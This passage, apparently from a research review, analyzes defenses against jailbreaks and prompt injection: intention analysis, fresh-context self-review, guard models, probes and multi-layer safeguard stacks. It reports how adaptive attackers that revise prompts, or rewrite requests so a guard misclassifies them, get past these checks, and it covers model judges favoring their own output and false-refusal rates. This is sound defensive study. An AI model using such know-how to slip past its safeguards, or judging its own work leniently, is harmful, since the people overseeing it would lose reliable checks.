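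The prompts from online communities give better evidence because GPT-3.5 graded the harmfulness of each answer. At the threshold Zhang and colleagues chose, its grades agreed with human judgments 93% of the time for undefended models and 99% of the time for models using intention analysis. Vicuna-7B's fall from 48.4% to 3.42% was measured on these prompts, so the large improvement is not just a product of word matching.

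A more serious limitation is that no attack in the study was optimized against intention analysis. For one of the automated attacks, the researchers used the weights of Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B to optimize a piece of text with no defense in place. They then added this fixed text to requests for all the models.

### Models judge better than they write

Even so, there is a good argument for letting a model screen its own inputs, because models often recognise a request as harmful when asked to judge it but comply when they receive it directly. Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Not Act on What You Know?*, measured this gap with 500 jailbreak prompts produced by one automated method. They gave each prompt to five models twice, once as an ordinary request and once to ask whether it was harmful. A GPT model graded the answers to the ordinary requests.

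The failure correlation φ follows from the formula for the joint miss rate and the reported rate at which the judge and the writer failed on the same prompt.

| Model | Writer fails | Judge fails | Both fail | Both, if independent | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.2% | 33.4% | 20.8% | 15.8% | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 65.0% | 8.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.4% | 16.0% | 13.8% | 14.8% | −0.10 |
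| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | undefined |
| Gemma-2-9B | 62.8% | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.8% | −0.11 |

On these prompts, the model usually classified a request as harmful even when it failed to refuse it. Qwen2.5-72B classified all 500 requests as harmful but gave harmful answers to 79% of them. If the developer had blocked every request the model classified as harmful, no attack would have succeeded. For Qwen2.5-7B, the same rule would have cut the failure rate from 92.4% to 13.8%, slightly lower than expected if classification and refusal failed independently.

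The results for the Llama models look less favorable. Llama-3.1-70B as judge missed 42 of the 500 prompts, and as writer it failed on 39 of those 42. Its φ of 0.18 is close to 0.22, the highest value possible with such unequal failure rates. The check was still worth having because the judge missed so few prompts. The negative φ values for the other two models are weak evidence, and Gemma-2-9B's is based on only six prompts that the judge missed.

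The choice of prompts also favors the judge. Ding and colleagues picked this attack method because it succeeds so often against models that are answering requests, and nobody had tuned the prompts to get past a judge as well. All 500 requests were harmful, so a model that called everything harmful would have scored 100%. Without a false refusal rate for the same judging prompt, we can't tell how much of Qwen2.5-72B's perfect score comes from distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, rather than from a tendency to call any request harmful.

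Ding and colleagues also looked for the gap inside three of the models by comparing internal activations for harmless requests, plainly harmful requests and jailbreaks. Jailbreaking moved the activations for a harmful request towards those for harmless ones, and adding an instruction to judge the request moved them back. The words that most influenced a model's output also overlapped more with the original harmful request when the model acted as judge than when it acted as writer (0.33 versus 0.16 in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B). The same weights can therefore process the same text quite differently under different instructions, which may be why sharing weights did less damage than one might expect.

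Recognizing that a request is harmful helps only if something makes the model act on that judgment. Ding and colleagues built a defense, SAGE, that tells the model to check the request for harm and refuse if it finds any. On seven fixed jailbreak methods, SAGE reduced average attack success, measured by refusal phrases, from 74% to 5% for Gemma-2-9B and from 67% to 1% for Qwen2.5-7B. When they removed the part that tells the model how to respond to what it finds and retested two of the methods, attack success on Qwen2.5-7B rose from almost zero to 58%. Intention analysis resembles this weakened version because it has no explicit rule linking the stated intention to a refusal.

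Three months later, Ding, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *SDGO*, reported the same gap in nearly all of seven models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, and tried to remove it through training. When a model had judged a request harmful, they rewarded it for a safe answer and penalized it for a harmful one. Attack success on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 81% to 0% against the four jailbreak methods used in training, and cases where the model's judgment and its answer disagreed fell from 68% to 1%. The model's answers became safer, but training of this kind leaves less for a self-check to catch, because it removes the cases where the model judges a request harmful but still answers it harmfully.

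The gap between recognising harmful requests and refusing them can also change when someone alters the model's weights. Kabir and Tiganj (2026), in *Behind Harmful Compliance*, found that some alterations left a model able to recognise harmful requests it no longer refused, while others damaged both abilities.

### Later tests and revised attacks

The models in the 2024 study are now old, and most were weak even for their time. Ding, Kuang and colleagues retested intention analysis on newer ones, still with fixed attacks and using the single-prompt version. Average attack success, measured by refusal phrases, fell from 74% to 49% for Gemma-2-9B, from 67% to 41% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 57% to 23% for Llama-3.1-8B. Against the jailbreak method from the 500-prompt experiment, the defense barely lowered attack success for Gemma and Qwen. It did better on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that writes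 out its thinking before it answers, reducing attack success from 84% to 17% on four methods, so it added protection beyond the model's own reasoning.

Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025), in *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, tested three attacks on models with intention analysis switched on, using 100 harmful requests. They counted an attack as successful only if GPT-4.1 gave the answer the highest possible harm score. One attack was fixed, and the other two repeatedly revised the prompt based on the defended model's responses. The first of these two needed only the model's replies, while the second could also use the probabilities the model assigned to its next words. Each cell gives the attack success rate without a defense and then with intention analysis.

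| Model | Fixed attack | Revised, using replies | Revised, using probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49% → 0% | 88% → 32% | 90% → 17% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 63% → 0% | 99% → 89% | 99% → 92% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 86% → 0% | 98% → 60% | 63% → 48% |

With revised attacks, the protection was substantial for Llama-3.1-8B, partial for GPT-4.1-mini and slight for Qwen-2.5-7B, so a developer who had seen only the first column would have wrongly thought the problem solved. Yeo and colleagues used the single-prompt version for GPT-4.1-mini, and two stages might have protected it better, but the two open models had the full method. The attackers kept revising until the final answer was harmful, with no special strategy for the analysis stage, so the results may understate what an attacker who targets that stage could achieve.

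Intention analysis also made models more likely to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to "smash" an exam. Yeo and colleagues attribute this to the repeated safety reminders. If they are right, part of the protection comes from general caution, which fits the finding that the method works fairly well even with meaningless intentions.

But the content of the analysis still matters. Yeo and colleagues read some of the intentions that models produced under attack and found that they often missed the hidden harm. They then trained models to state intentions accurately, using 100 jailbreak prompts and a larger set of harmless ones. Success rates for the two revised attacks fell to 19% and 7% on Llama-3.1-8B, and to 22% and 49% on Qwen-2.5-7B. Yeo and colleagues also pasted the trained models' intentions into the prompts of ordinary models, along with attacks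 that had previously succeeded. This stopped nearly all of the attacks on GPT-4.1-mini and many on Llama-3.1-8B, but fewer on Qwen-2.5-7B. So a good analysis can help a model that didn't write it, at least when the attacker can't revise the attack afterwards.

Another defense takes advantage of shared weights and context to counter *indirect prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads while working, such as a web page or an email. In *Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis*, Kang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) have the model list, as part of its reasoning, every instruction it is about to follow. A fixed matching rule then traces each instruction to its source. If one came from untrusted material, the system removes that passage and runs the model again. The model only has to report what it is going to do, without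 judging whether an instruction is malicious. Kang and colleagues argue that the same model in the same context is best placed to report this accurately.

The comparison was a more ordinary self-check, in which the same model receives a separate prompt asking it to detect injected instructions. The attacker knew how each defense worked and adapted to it. For Qwen3-32B on a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, the ordinary check let through 25.9% of fixed attacks and 65.9% of the strongest adaptive ones, hardly better than the 72.3% that succeeded with no defense. With the list and the matching rule, the rates were 4.3% and 9.2%.

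However, the list was far from complete. Under the strongest attack, the model carried out 10.9% of all the instructions in the test without having listed them. These unlisted instructions made up more than a third of those it carried out. A matching rule can't trace an unlisted instruction, so an attacker who could reliably keep an instruction off the list would also get past the rule.

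## A model reviewing its own answer in a fresh context

Intention analysis leaves the attacker's text in the model's context while it writes its final answer. A developer can instead have the model answer as usual, then judge in a fresh context whether its reply is harmful. The model sees only the reply during this check, so the attacker's prompt can't directly influence its judgment. An attacker can still try to get the answer in a form that the model won't recognise as harmful.

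*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) tests this kind of review on two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. It combines the review with two *input defenses*, which change what the model reads before it answers. *Spotlighting* places markers around the user's message and tells the model to treat everything between them as data, not instructions. The *self-reminder* adds a note about the model's safety obligations after the message. The full *layered defense* applies both to every request, then reviews every reply and replaces any that the reviewer labels harmful with a refusal. The review takes little extra compute because the reviewer writes only one word.

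The tests used 300 harmful behaviors from HarmBench, a public collection. The fixed test used one prompt for each behavior. In the adaptive test, another language model acted as the attacker and had up to ten attempts at each behavior. It could send prompts and read the replies, but it couldn't see the target model's internals or the developer's instructions and wasn't told which defense it faced. A separate classifier decided whether each attempt had succeeded. Attack success rates were as follows.

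| Defense | Qwen, fixed | Qwen, adaptive | Llama, fixed | Llama, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Self-reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

The layered defense did best in every column, but on Qwen the adaptive attacker still beat it on nearly half of the behaviors. On Llama, its lead over the self-reminder alone against the adaptive attacker is small enough to be due to chance. The two input defenses looked equally good on Llama in the fixed test, but they differed greatly once the attacker could try again.

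The adaptive figures may be somewhat too high. The attack on a behavior ended as soon as the classifier reported a success, so ten attempts gave the classifier ten chances to mistake a harmless reply for a harmful one. On the other hand, a real attacker could make more than ten attempts.

### How much the review caught

Bayoumi and colleagues recorded every reply that the review blocked, so they could work out how much the two input defenses alone would have let through on the fixed test, which was 18.3% on Qwen and 6.0% on Llama. The review stopped 26 of the 55 behaviors that got past those defenses on Qwen (47%) and 6 of the 18 on Llama (33%). With so few cases, the true share could range from about 35% to 60% on Qwen and from 16% to 56% on Llama, so we can't tell which model is the better reviewer.

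Adding the self-reminder to spotlighting lowered attack success on Qwen by only two points, from 20.3% to 18.3%, while the review lowered it by almost nine more.

Even so, the reviewer missed more than half of the harmful replies it read. The reviewer and the writer have the same weights, so a shared blind spot could explain this. To find out, we would also need to know how often the same reviewer misses harmful text that another model wrote.

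No such breakdown exists for the adaptive test. A blocked reply changed what the attacker tried next, so we can't reconstruct what would have happened without the review. The best available comparison is with the stronger single input defense. On Qwen, the attacker beat spotlighting on 170 behaviors and the layered defense on 135, a reduction of about a fifth. On Llama, it beat the self-reminder on 49 and the layered defense on 35, a reduction of 29%. If the two input defenses together are at least as strong as the better one alone, the review can't have contributed more than these reductions.

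On Qwen, the review removed nearly half of the remaining successful attacks on the fixed test, but probably no more than a fifth under adaptive attack. We should expect a reviewer that misses about half of harmful replies to help less against an adaptive attacker. If its misses were independent, an attacker who got the model to write three harmful replies would have about a 90% chance of getting at least one past the review.

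### More attempts or better information

Bayoumi and colleagues used a random sample of 100 behaviors with Qwen to separate the effect of extra attempts from the effect of reading the replies. In one version of the attack, they hid the replies and told the attacker only that each attempt had failed.

| Defense | Fixed test | Ten attempts, replies hidden | Ten attempts, replies visible |
|---|---|---|---|
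| None | 33 | 70 | 72 |
| Layered | 11 | 41 | 48 |

Most of the increase came from the extra attempts. The attacker did slightly better when it could read the replies, but neither difference was statistically significant. A sample of 100 is too small to rule out a real effect of several points on the layered defense. Making refusals less informative probably won't help developers much, at least against an attacker of this quality.

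The results also show that some behaviors are much harder to obtain than others. If each attempt on the undefended Qwen had an independent 34% chance of success whatever the behavior, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 98% of the time, but the actual figure was 74.3%. The success rate of the attacker's first attempts was within seven points of 34%, a difference too small to explain the gap.

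### Whether the input defenses fail together

Bayoumi and colleagues argue that input defenses share a weakness because each relies on the model obeying an added instruction about how to treat the prompt. As evidence, they report that in the adaptive test on Qwen, 73% of the behaviors lost under spotlighting were also lost under the self-reminder.

The self-reminder failed on 60.3% of all behaviors, so we would expect an overlap of about 60% even if the two defenses failed independently. The reported overlap gives a φ of roughly 0.30 by the formula for the joint miss rate.

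A repeat run helps show whether 0.30 is large. The researchers attacked the same 100 behaviors with a new random seed and got the same totals, 72 with no defense and 48 with the layered defense, but about a quarter of the behaviors changed outcome. This implies a φ of about 0.4 between the two runs with no defense and about 0.5 between the two runs with the layered defense. Chance affects these attacks so much that even two runs of the same setup have a φ well below 1. A φ of 0.30 between two different input defenses is therefore fairly close to the most overlap in failures they could show.

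However, case difficulty alone could produce a correlation of 0.30 between any two defenses placed in front of Qwen, without the shared weakness that Bayoumi and colleagues describe. The undefended model had no added instruction to disobey, yet its failures in one run still predicted its failures in the next.

In an earlier version of the layered defense, a classifier scored each prompt, and only prompts it flagged as risky went through the input defenses. The classifier cleared 116 of the 300 harmful prompts, and those 116 accounted for 73% of all successful attacks. On the fixed test, 26.3% of attacks succeeded against this design, so about 58 of the 116 cleared prompts succeeded, or 50%, compared with 34% of the whole collection when Qwen had no defense. Prompts that got past the classifier were therefore more likely than average to get past Qwen, with a φ of about 0.27. Neither the classifier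 nor the undefended Qwen used an added instruction, yet their failures were about as correlated as those of the two input defenses.

Bayoumi and colleagues dropped the classifier because every harmful prompt it missed reached the model with no protection at all.

### False refusals

Without the classifier, harmless requests also go through the whole defense, which increases false refusals. On 250 safe prompts from XSTest that are worded to resemble harmful ones, the false refusal rate rose from 9.6% to 19.6% on Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% on Llama. Ordinary users would see far fewer false refusals because most of their questions don't sound dangerous. Refusals of 200 harmful prompts with similar wording rose by only 1.5 percentage points on each model.

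The review caused 16 of Qwen's 49 false refusals and 4 of Llama's 64. Bayoumi and colleagues conclude that the input defenses cause most of the false refusals, but they overlook the prompts that the models refused even without a defense.

| | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Refused with no defense | 24 | 20 |
| Added by the input defenses | 9 | 40 |
| Added by the review | 16 | 4 |
| Total | 49 | 64 |

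The conclusion is clearly right for Llama. For Qwen, nearly two-thirds of the increase came from the review, so removing the input defenses would save less than the researchers suggest.

These counts also show how well the reviewers told harmful replies from harmless ones. Qwen flagged 47% of the harmful replies it reviewed and about 7% of its replies to safe prompts. Llama flagged 33% and 2%, respectively. Llama may have caught a smaller share of harmful replies only because it was more reluctant to flag anything.

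### Weights or context

Every review in the study used the same weights that produced the answer, in a fresh context. The study didn't test a reviewer from another model family or a review inside the original conversation, so we can't say how much the fresh context helped or how much the shared weights hurt.

Only 7% of the attacks that beat a defended Qwen also worked when the researchers replayed them once against Llama behind the same defense. This is weak evidence that a different model would have different weaknesses, because prompts written in advance, with no defense in mind, succeeded against defended versions of Llama at a similar rate, 4% to 8%. The replay also changed both the response model and the reviewer, so it doesn't isolate the effect of changing the reviewer.

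Experiments on programming and document review come closer to the missing comparison. Khullar and colleagues found that models rated their own patches too favorably within the conversation that produced them. When they used the same arrangement with another model's patches, the ratings separated working patches from broken ones almost perfectly, as they also did when a model rated its own patches in a fresh context. The leniency therefore depended on the model both having written the patch and seeing it in its own turn. A fresh context would solve the problem if this were the only cause.

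Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, found that writing and review don't fail together when a model checks its own code in a fresh context. They had ten current models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, review their own and each other's code. Each model contributed 109 wrong implementations, each paired with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model. Reviewers worked in a fresh environment, weren't told who had written the code, and could write and run tests.

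The three OpenAI models accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations and 37% to 52% of other models'. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own and 75% of the others'. For most of the remaining reviewers the difference was small or absent, but they accepted nearly all wrong code regardless of which model wrote it, so the two rates could not have differed much.

The three OpenAI models also rejected only 14% to 34% of their own correct code, compared with 45% to 61% of other models' correct code. So they approved more of their own code whether it was right or wrong, and they were about equally bad at telling right code from wrong no matter which model wrote it. Overall, the ten reviewers' verdicts were right only 53% of the time. Having a different model review the code would have blocked more wrong code in these cases, but mainly because that reviewer was stricter.

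The two studies probably disagree because they tested different kinds of mistakes. Khullar and colleagues had models write each patch in a single pass. In the other study, the wrong code came from agents that had worked on a request, usually tested the result and declared it finished. A fresh context removes the influence of the earlier conversation, but if an agent misread the request, a copy with the same weights may well misread it again and write tests that share the mistake.

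A different model can find some errors that the original model misses when it reviews its own work. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, extended his earlier experiment with 150 planted errors by adding reviewers from other developers. Claude Opus 4.6 had written the material. With the same prompt and a fresh session, GPT-5.4 had an F1 score of 32.1% and Claude had 28.6%, a difference that could easily be chance. In the first run, Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common. Together they found 85, while two reviews by Claude found 64 between them.

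This result supports mixing models less strongly than it seems to. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, and the difference was not significant, so the mixed pair's gain over two Claude reviews may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer. The two models' misses were also correlated (φ of about 0.31), despite their different developers. The evidence is also shaky because Song couldn't check the Claude records against the original output, and the study used an automatic matching rule, which nobody had audited by hand, to determine which errors a review had found.

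The reviewer's ability can matter more than its independence. In an experiment by Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 wrote solutions to 116 programming problems, and then each model reviewed both sets. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft, couldn't run any code, and had to submit a final program. These are the shares of final programs that passed the hidden tests:

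| Writer | No review | Reviewed by the same model | Reviewed by the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 89.7% |

GPT-5.5 improved its own programs considerably, fixing 21 and breaking 6. Claude improved GPT-5.5's programs slightly more than GPT-5.5 did. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, it fixed 3 and broke 13. The reviewers could rewrite the solution, unlike a safety reviewer that can only approve or block a reply, so this is partly a test of which model is better at solving the problem. When Claude reviewed GPT-5.5's drafts, the result was close to what Claude achieved alone.

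### Favoring one's own output

*Self-preference* is a model's tendency to judge its own output more favorably than it deserves. It could weaken a review even in a fresh context, because hiding the author's name doesn't hide the author's style or way of thinking. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) reports that the tendency persists when authorship is hidden, and distinguishes unjustified self-preference from cases in which a model prefers its own answer because it is better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) reports that the bias is influenced by both the response's style and the data used in the later stages of the judge's training. If so, a sibling model trained on much the same data may share the bias.

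Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured self-preference on tasks where a program could check the answer. Twelve judges decided whether outputs met simple requirements, such as containing no commas, or whether code would pass particular tests. Among the requirements that outputs had failed, the researchers counted how often judges wrongly marked them as met. They divided each judge's error rate on its own output by its error rate on output from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

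On the simple requirements, most ratios were between 1 and 1.5, and only two judges had ratios reliably different from 1. On code, eight of the twelve judges clearly favored their own answers. GPT-5's verdicts were right 97% of the time, but its ratio was 20 because it was far more likely to make a mistake when judging its own failures.

This is the worst pattern for a self-check, because the judge would look almost perfect when tested on other models' output. Case difficulty may explain some of the effect, since a strong model fails mainly on hard tests, which are also hard to judge, while weaker models fail on easy ones too. Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference remains when they control for difficulty, but the ratio of 20 comes from the comparison without that control.

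Pombal and colleagues found similar favoritism towards other models in the judge's family. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), judges ranking anonymous medical answers placed their own family's answers an average of 1.27 positions higher than other judges did. That average includes each judge's own answers, so it doesn't show how much a judge favors other models in its family. In Pombal and colleagues' experiment, a majority vote among judges from five families reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

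These judges were all assessing correctness or quality. A safety reviewer decides whether a text is harmful, and the evidence of favoritism in that task is much weaker. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, found no strong pattern of judges giving lower failure rates to models from their own family. *MHSafeEval* (2026), which covers mental health conversations, compared the verdicts of an OpenAI judge and a Google judge. They agreed about equally often on replies from the two companies' models, 60% of the time for GPT-3.5 and 62% for Gemini 2.5. This doesn't rule out favoritism, because if each judge were lenient toward its own company's model, the judges would disagree about both models, and the two agreement rates could still be the same.

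Anthropic has tested whether its models rate a transcript more favorably when told that Claude wrote it. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the label raised Mythos Preview's ratings by less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, while the older Claude Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favoritism. The test measures the effect of a label, but a reviewer in a fresh context gets no label and can recognise its own work only from the text.

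## Seven safeguards around one model, measured together

Those experiments paired one reviewer with one writer, but a deployed model may have several safeguards around it. Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an open model with weak safety training, to find out how much of their joint failure comes from case difficulty. They attacked the safeguards individually, in selected pairs and all together.

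| Safeguard | What it does | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood filter | Blocks prompts containing very improbable text | The response model's word probabilities |
| Middle-layer probe | Classifies activations from the middle of the network | The response model's activations |
| Early-layer probe | Classifies activations from near the input | The response model's activations |
| Refusal-priming prompt | Adds an instruction that makes refusal more likely | The response model's answer |
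| Perturbation aggregator | Runs the model on four copies of the prompt with some characters changed, then returns a refusal or an answer by majority | The response model's answers |
| Guard model | Judges the request and the reply against a safety policy | A separate network with 8 billion parameters |
| Token-anomaly statistic | Flags unusual-looking text with a fixed formula | The prompt alone |

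The entry for the likelihood filter is uncertain because Alotaibi and Ahmed first describe the filter as using the response model's own probabilities, but later list it among the safeguards that never consult the model. Its block rates were the same on both response models they tested, but every rate was 0% or 100%, so the match doesn't show which description is right.

None of the seven safeguards prompts the response model to judge whether a request is harmful, so the experiment doesn't test a self-check directly. The probes come closest because they use the response model's internal computations. The guard has its own weights, but it appears to be a version of Meta's Llama Guard. If so, it belongs to the same model family as Vicuna, which is also based on a Llama model.

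The attacker was a program that was given the safeguard's identity, could test candidate prompts against the safeguard and could read the response model's probabilities. It worked on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public collection, and tried a median of 720 candidates per request. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran this main attack three times against each safeguard, for 300 attempts per safeguard. In a second attack, a language model wrote the prompts and tried only 24 candidates per request. An automated grader decided which replies were harmful. The first two columns of figures give attack success rates, and the last gives the false refusal rate on 100 harmless prompts written as counterparts to the harmful ones.

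| Safeguard | Main attack | Second attack | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Likelihood filter | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Token-anomaly statistic | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Early-layer probe | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Middle-layer probe | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Perturbation aggregator | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% | 26% |

Against the main attack, five of the seven safeguards made no measurable difference, the aggregator made a small one, and the guard made a large one. But the second attack got past the guard six times as often as the main attack did, even though it used a thirtieth as many candidates. According to Alotaibi and Ahmed, the second attack rewrites a request so that the guard classifies it as harmless.

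They add that the guard is still useful because 81% of these attempts failed. However, 78% also failed with no safeguard. The comparison somewhat understates the guard's effect, because each attack on a safeguard started from the prompts produced by the attack on the undefended model and then searched further. Even so, the guard seems to have added little against the second attack, while the refusal-priming prompt, which had looked useless, did best.

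### Three kinds of joint failure

Suppose a stack has a filter that blocks strange-looking text and a guard that blocks text with a harmful meaning. An attacker takes ten harmful requests and attacks each safeguard separately. Eight get past the filter when worded to look like ordinary prose, and the same eight get past the guard when disguised as gibberish. Because the two safeguards fail on the same requests, φ is 1.

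When all sixteen prompts go to both safeguards, the filter stops the gibberish and the guard stops the prose, so no prompt gets past both and the joint miss rate is zero.

Neither result shows whether any prompts both look ordinary and hide their meaning. If such prompts exist, an attack on both safeguards together could get all eight requests through; otherwise, none will get through.

Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore measured three quantities:

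- whether the same requests are vulnerable when the attacker works on each safeguard separately
- whether two safeguards fail on the same prompt
- how often an attack on the whole stack succeeds

Developers mostly care about attacks on the whole stack, but the three are easy to confuse. Alotaibi and Ahmed say an earlier version of their study measured whether the same requests were vulnerable but described this as the safeguards failing on the same inputs.

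### The control without safeguards

Alotaibi and Ahmed recorded which of the 100 requests succeeded against each safeguard, then calculated φ for every pair of safeguards to see whether the same requests tended to succeed against both. The fifteen pairs that didn't include the guard had φ values between 0.49 and 0.65. By themselves, these figures suggest that the safeguards share a serious weakness.

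But the attack also tends to succeed on the same requests when there is no safeguard. In three runs against undefended Vicuna, each with a different random seed, the average φ between two runs was 0.620. Five of the fifteen pairs exceeded this, by at most 0.026. That excess is too small to be meaningful, because the three values behind the average range from 0.564 to 0.658 and the uncertainty interval for a typical pair is 0.34 wide.

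The result held up under two checks. A human annotator relabeled 618 replies, most of which had been difficult for the grader. With those labels, the control fell to 0.594 and no pair exceeded it. With the second attack, φ between undefended runs was only 0.296, but again just one pair exceeded it, by 0.030.

Case difficulty is the obvious reason for two undefended runs to agree. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured each request's difficulty by how often it succeeded against undefended Vicuna. Controlling for difficulty reduced the average φ between two safeguards' failures, across the fifteen pairs, from 0.585 to 0.171, a drop of 71%. They also fitted a statistical model in which difficulty was the only factor the safeguards shared. It predicted an average φ of 0.487, or 83% of the observed value. Eckhardt and Lee had described the same effect of difficulty for independently written programs.

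The safeguards are still not independent. The likelihood filter failed on 72% of requests and the token-anomaly statistic on 74%. If these failures had been independent, the two would have failed together on 53% of requests, but they failed together on 65%.

The experiment also doesn't show that shared weights caused the failures, since the correlation was just as high with no safeguards present. But it can't rule shared weights out, because Alotaibi and Ahmed measured difficulty on Vicuna itself. Vicuna's weights partly determine how readily it complies with a request, so a blind spot in those weights that misled both the model and a probe would count as difficulty, and the analysis would remove it. As Alotaibi and Ahmed acknowledge, testing the explanation would require changing the response model while keeping the safeguards fixed.

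Most of the safeguards also had almost no effect. Attacking Vicuna behind a filter that blocks nothing is effectively attacking Vicuna alone, so the results should match an undefended run about as well as two undefended runs match each other. That match is weak evidence about whether two checkers that usually work would fail together.

The guard did work against the main attack, and its φ with the other safeguards was between 0.01 and 0.11. The φ for the guard and the likelihood filter was 0.11, the highest value their unequal failure rates allow. Although it is close to zero, it doesn't show that the two fail independently. All nine requests that got past the guard also got past the filter, but with so few, this could easily be chance.

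*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) reproduced the correlated failures in language models that judge an AI agent's actions, but it tested them on fixed cases with no adaptive attacker.

### The same prompts sent to every safeguard

Alotaibi and Ahmed next collected the 800 final prompts from one run of the main attack, 100 aimed at each safeguard and 100 at undefended Vicuna. They sent all 800 to every safeguard. The guard blocked 786, the middle-layer probe 30, the token-anomaly statistic 7, and the likelihood filter and early-layer probe none.

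The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe had a φ of exactly 1 because both passed every prompt on to Vicuna, and all the failures were Vicuna's own. Each also had a φ of 1 with the undefended model, which confirms that neither safeguard changed the outcome. Someone who saw only the φ between the two safeguards would wrongly conclude that they had identical blind spots.

The refusal-priming prompt and the aggregator did change Vicuna's answers, and their φ with the undefended model was lower, at 0.645 and 0.440. In 18 of the 21 pairs, at most one safeguard changed the answers. For these pairs, φ between the two safeguards was within 0.04 of the lower of their φ values with the undefended model. Measuring these pairs therefore added almost nothing to comparing each safeguard with the undefended model.

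The prompts were also hardly specialized. Excluding the guard, they succeeded 71.7% of the time against the safeguard they targeted and 69.5% of the time against the others. These rates are close mostly because four of the defenses left the target model unchanged, although a similar result would usually count as evidence that attacks carry over between defenses. All the shared-prompt results come from a single run.

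### Attacks on the assembled stack

A developer who has tested each safeguard separately might predict that a request will get past the full stack only if it got past every safeguard in those tests. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared this prediction with the results of attacks on the full stack.

| Stack | Attack success | Predicted from separate attacks | Best single safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 2.3% | 1.7% | 3.0% |
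| Six, without the guard | 57.3% | 47.3% | 64.7% |

They also attacked four pairs of safeguards, and the attack on each pair succeeded 7 to 9 percentage points more often than predicted. They conclude that testing safeguards separately makes a stack look stronger than it is, and say the gap comes from interactions between the safeguards.

The advice to test the assembled stack is sound, but the explanation for the gap is doubtful because chance alone could produce it. The prediction counts a request as a successful attack only if a separate attack succeeds against each safeguard, and each attack involves some luck. Two runs against undefended Vicuna each succeed on 74% of requests, and with a correlation (φ) of 0.62 between them, both succeed on about 67%. For two safeguards that do nothing, this method would therefore predict an attack success rate of 67% when the true rate is 74%. That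 7-point gap is about as large as the gaps for the four real pairs. For six safeguards that do nothing, the prediction would be roughly 50%, depending on how difficulty varies between requests. Chance could therefore explain the ten-point gap for the six-member stack without any interaction between the safeguards.

The comparison with the best single safeguard is fairer because both figures come from attacks that had to succeed only once. None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member alone. The six safeguards together did about 7 points better than the aggregator alone, though the uncertainty intervals overlap.

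Adding the other six safeguards to the guard reduced the number of successful attacks from nine to seven out of 300, which could be chance. The results for the second attack cover only single safeguards, so they don't show whether the other six would help where the guard is weak.

### False refusals in the assembled stack

The full stack refused 83% of the harmless prompts, compared with 26% for Vicuna with the guard alone. Adding the other six safeguards would therefore have more than tripled the false refusals while making the model almost no safer against the main attack.

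If the stack had refused only the harmless prompts that at least one safeguard refused when tested alone, its false refusal rate would have been 60%. If false refusals were independent across safeguards, the rate would have been 81%, so the safeguards tend to refuse the same harmless prompts. This overlap is good for users because a second safeguard then adds fewer false refusals.

Combining the safeguards canceled that benefit, because the stack refused another 23 prompts that no safeguard had refused alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that the refusal-priming prompt and the aggregator both alter how Vicuna generates its answer, and believe that together they cause refusals that neither causes alone. This is plausible, and testing just those two together would help confirm it. The stack also refused 398 of 400 harmless prompts from OR-Bench, a collection built to measure false refusals.

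*DefenseComposer* (2026) describes similar interference in a stack of four defenses against prompt injection. Of 38 failures on harmless tasks, 30 occurred because blocks compounded or because one defense's changes led to a refusal or rewrite later in the stack. For example, paraphrasing the input changed wording that a later defense needed. When the researchers preserved the information that later defenses relied on, the system's score on harmless tasks rose from 5% to 35%.

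### A response model that refuses more

Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the experiment on Llama-2-7B-Chat, which refuses far more readily than Vicuna. With no safeguard, the main attack succeeded on only about 15% of requests, too few for a useful control. The three values of φ between undefended runs were 0.50, 0.24 and 0.17. After two runs, the control was 0.50 and no pair of safeguards exceeded it, which would have seemed to confirm the Vicuna result, but the third run produced the two lower values and removed that support. Difficulty accounted for only 34% of the association between safeguards, compared with 71% on Vicuna, so developers can't assume the same percentage for other models.

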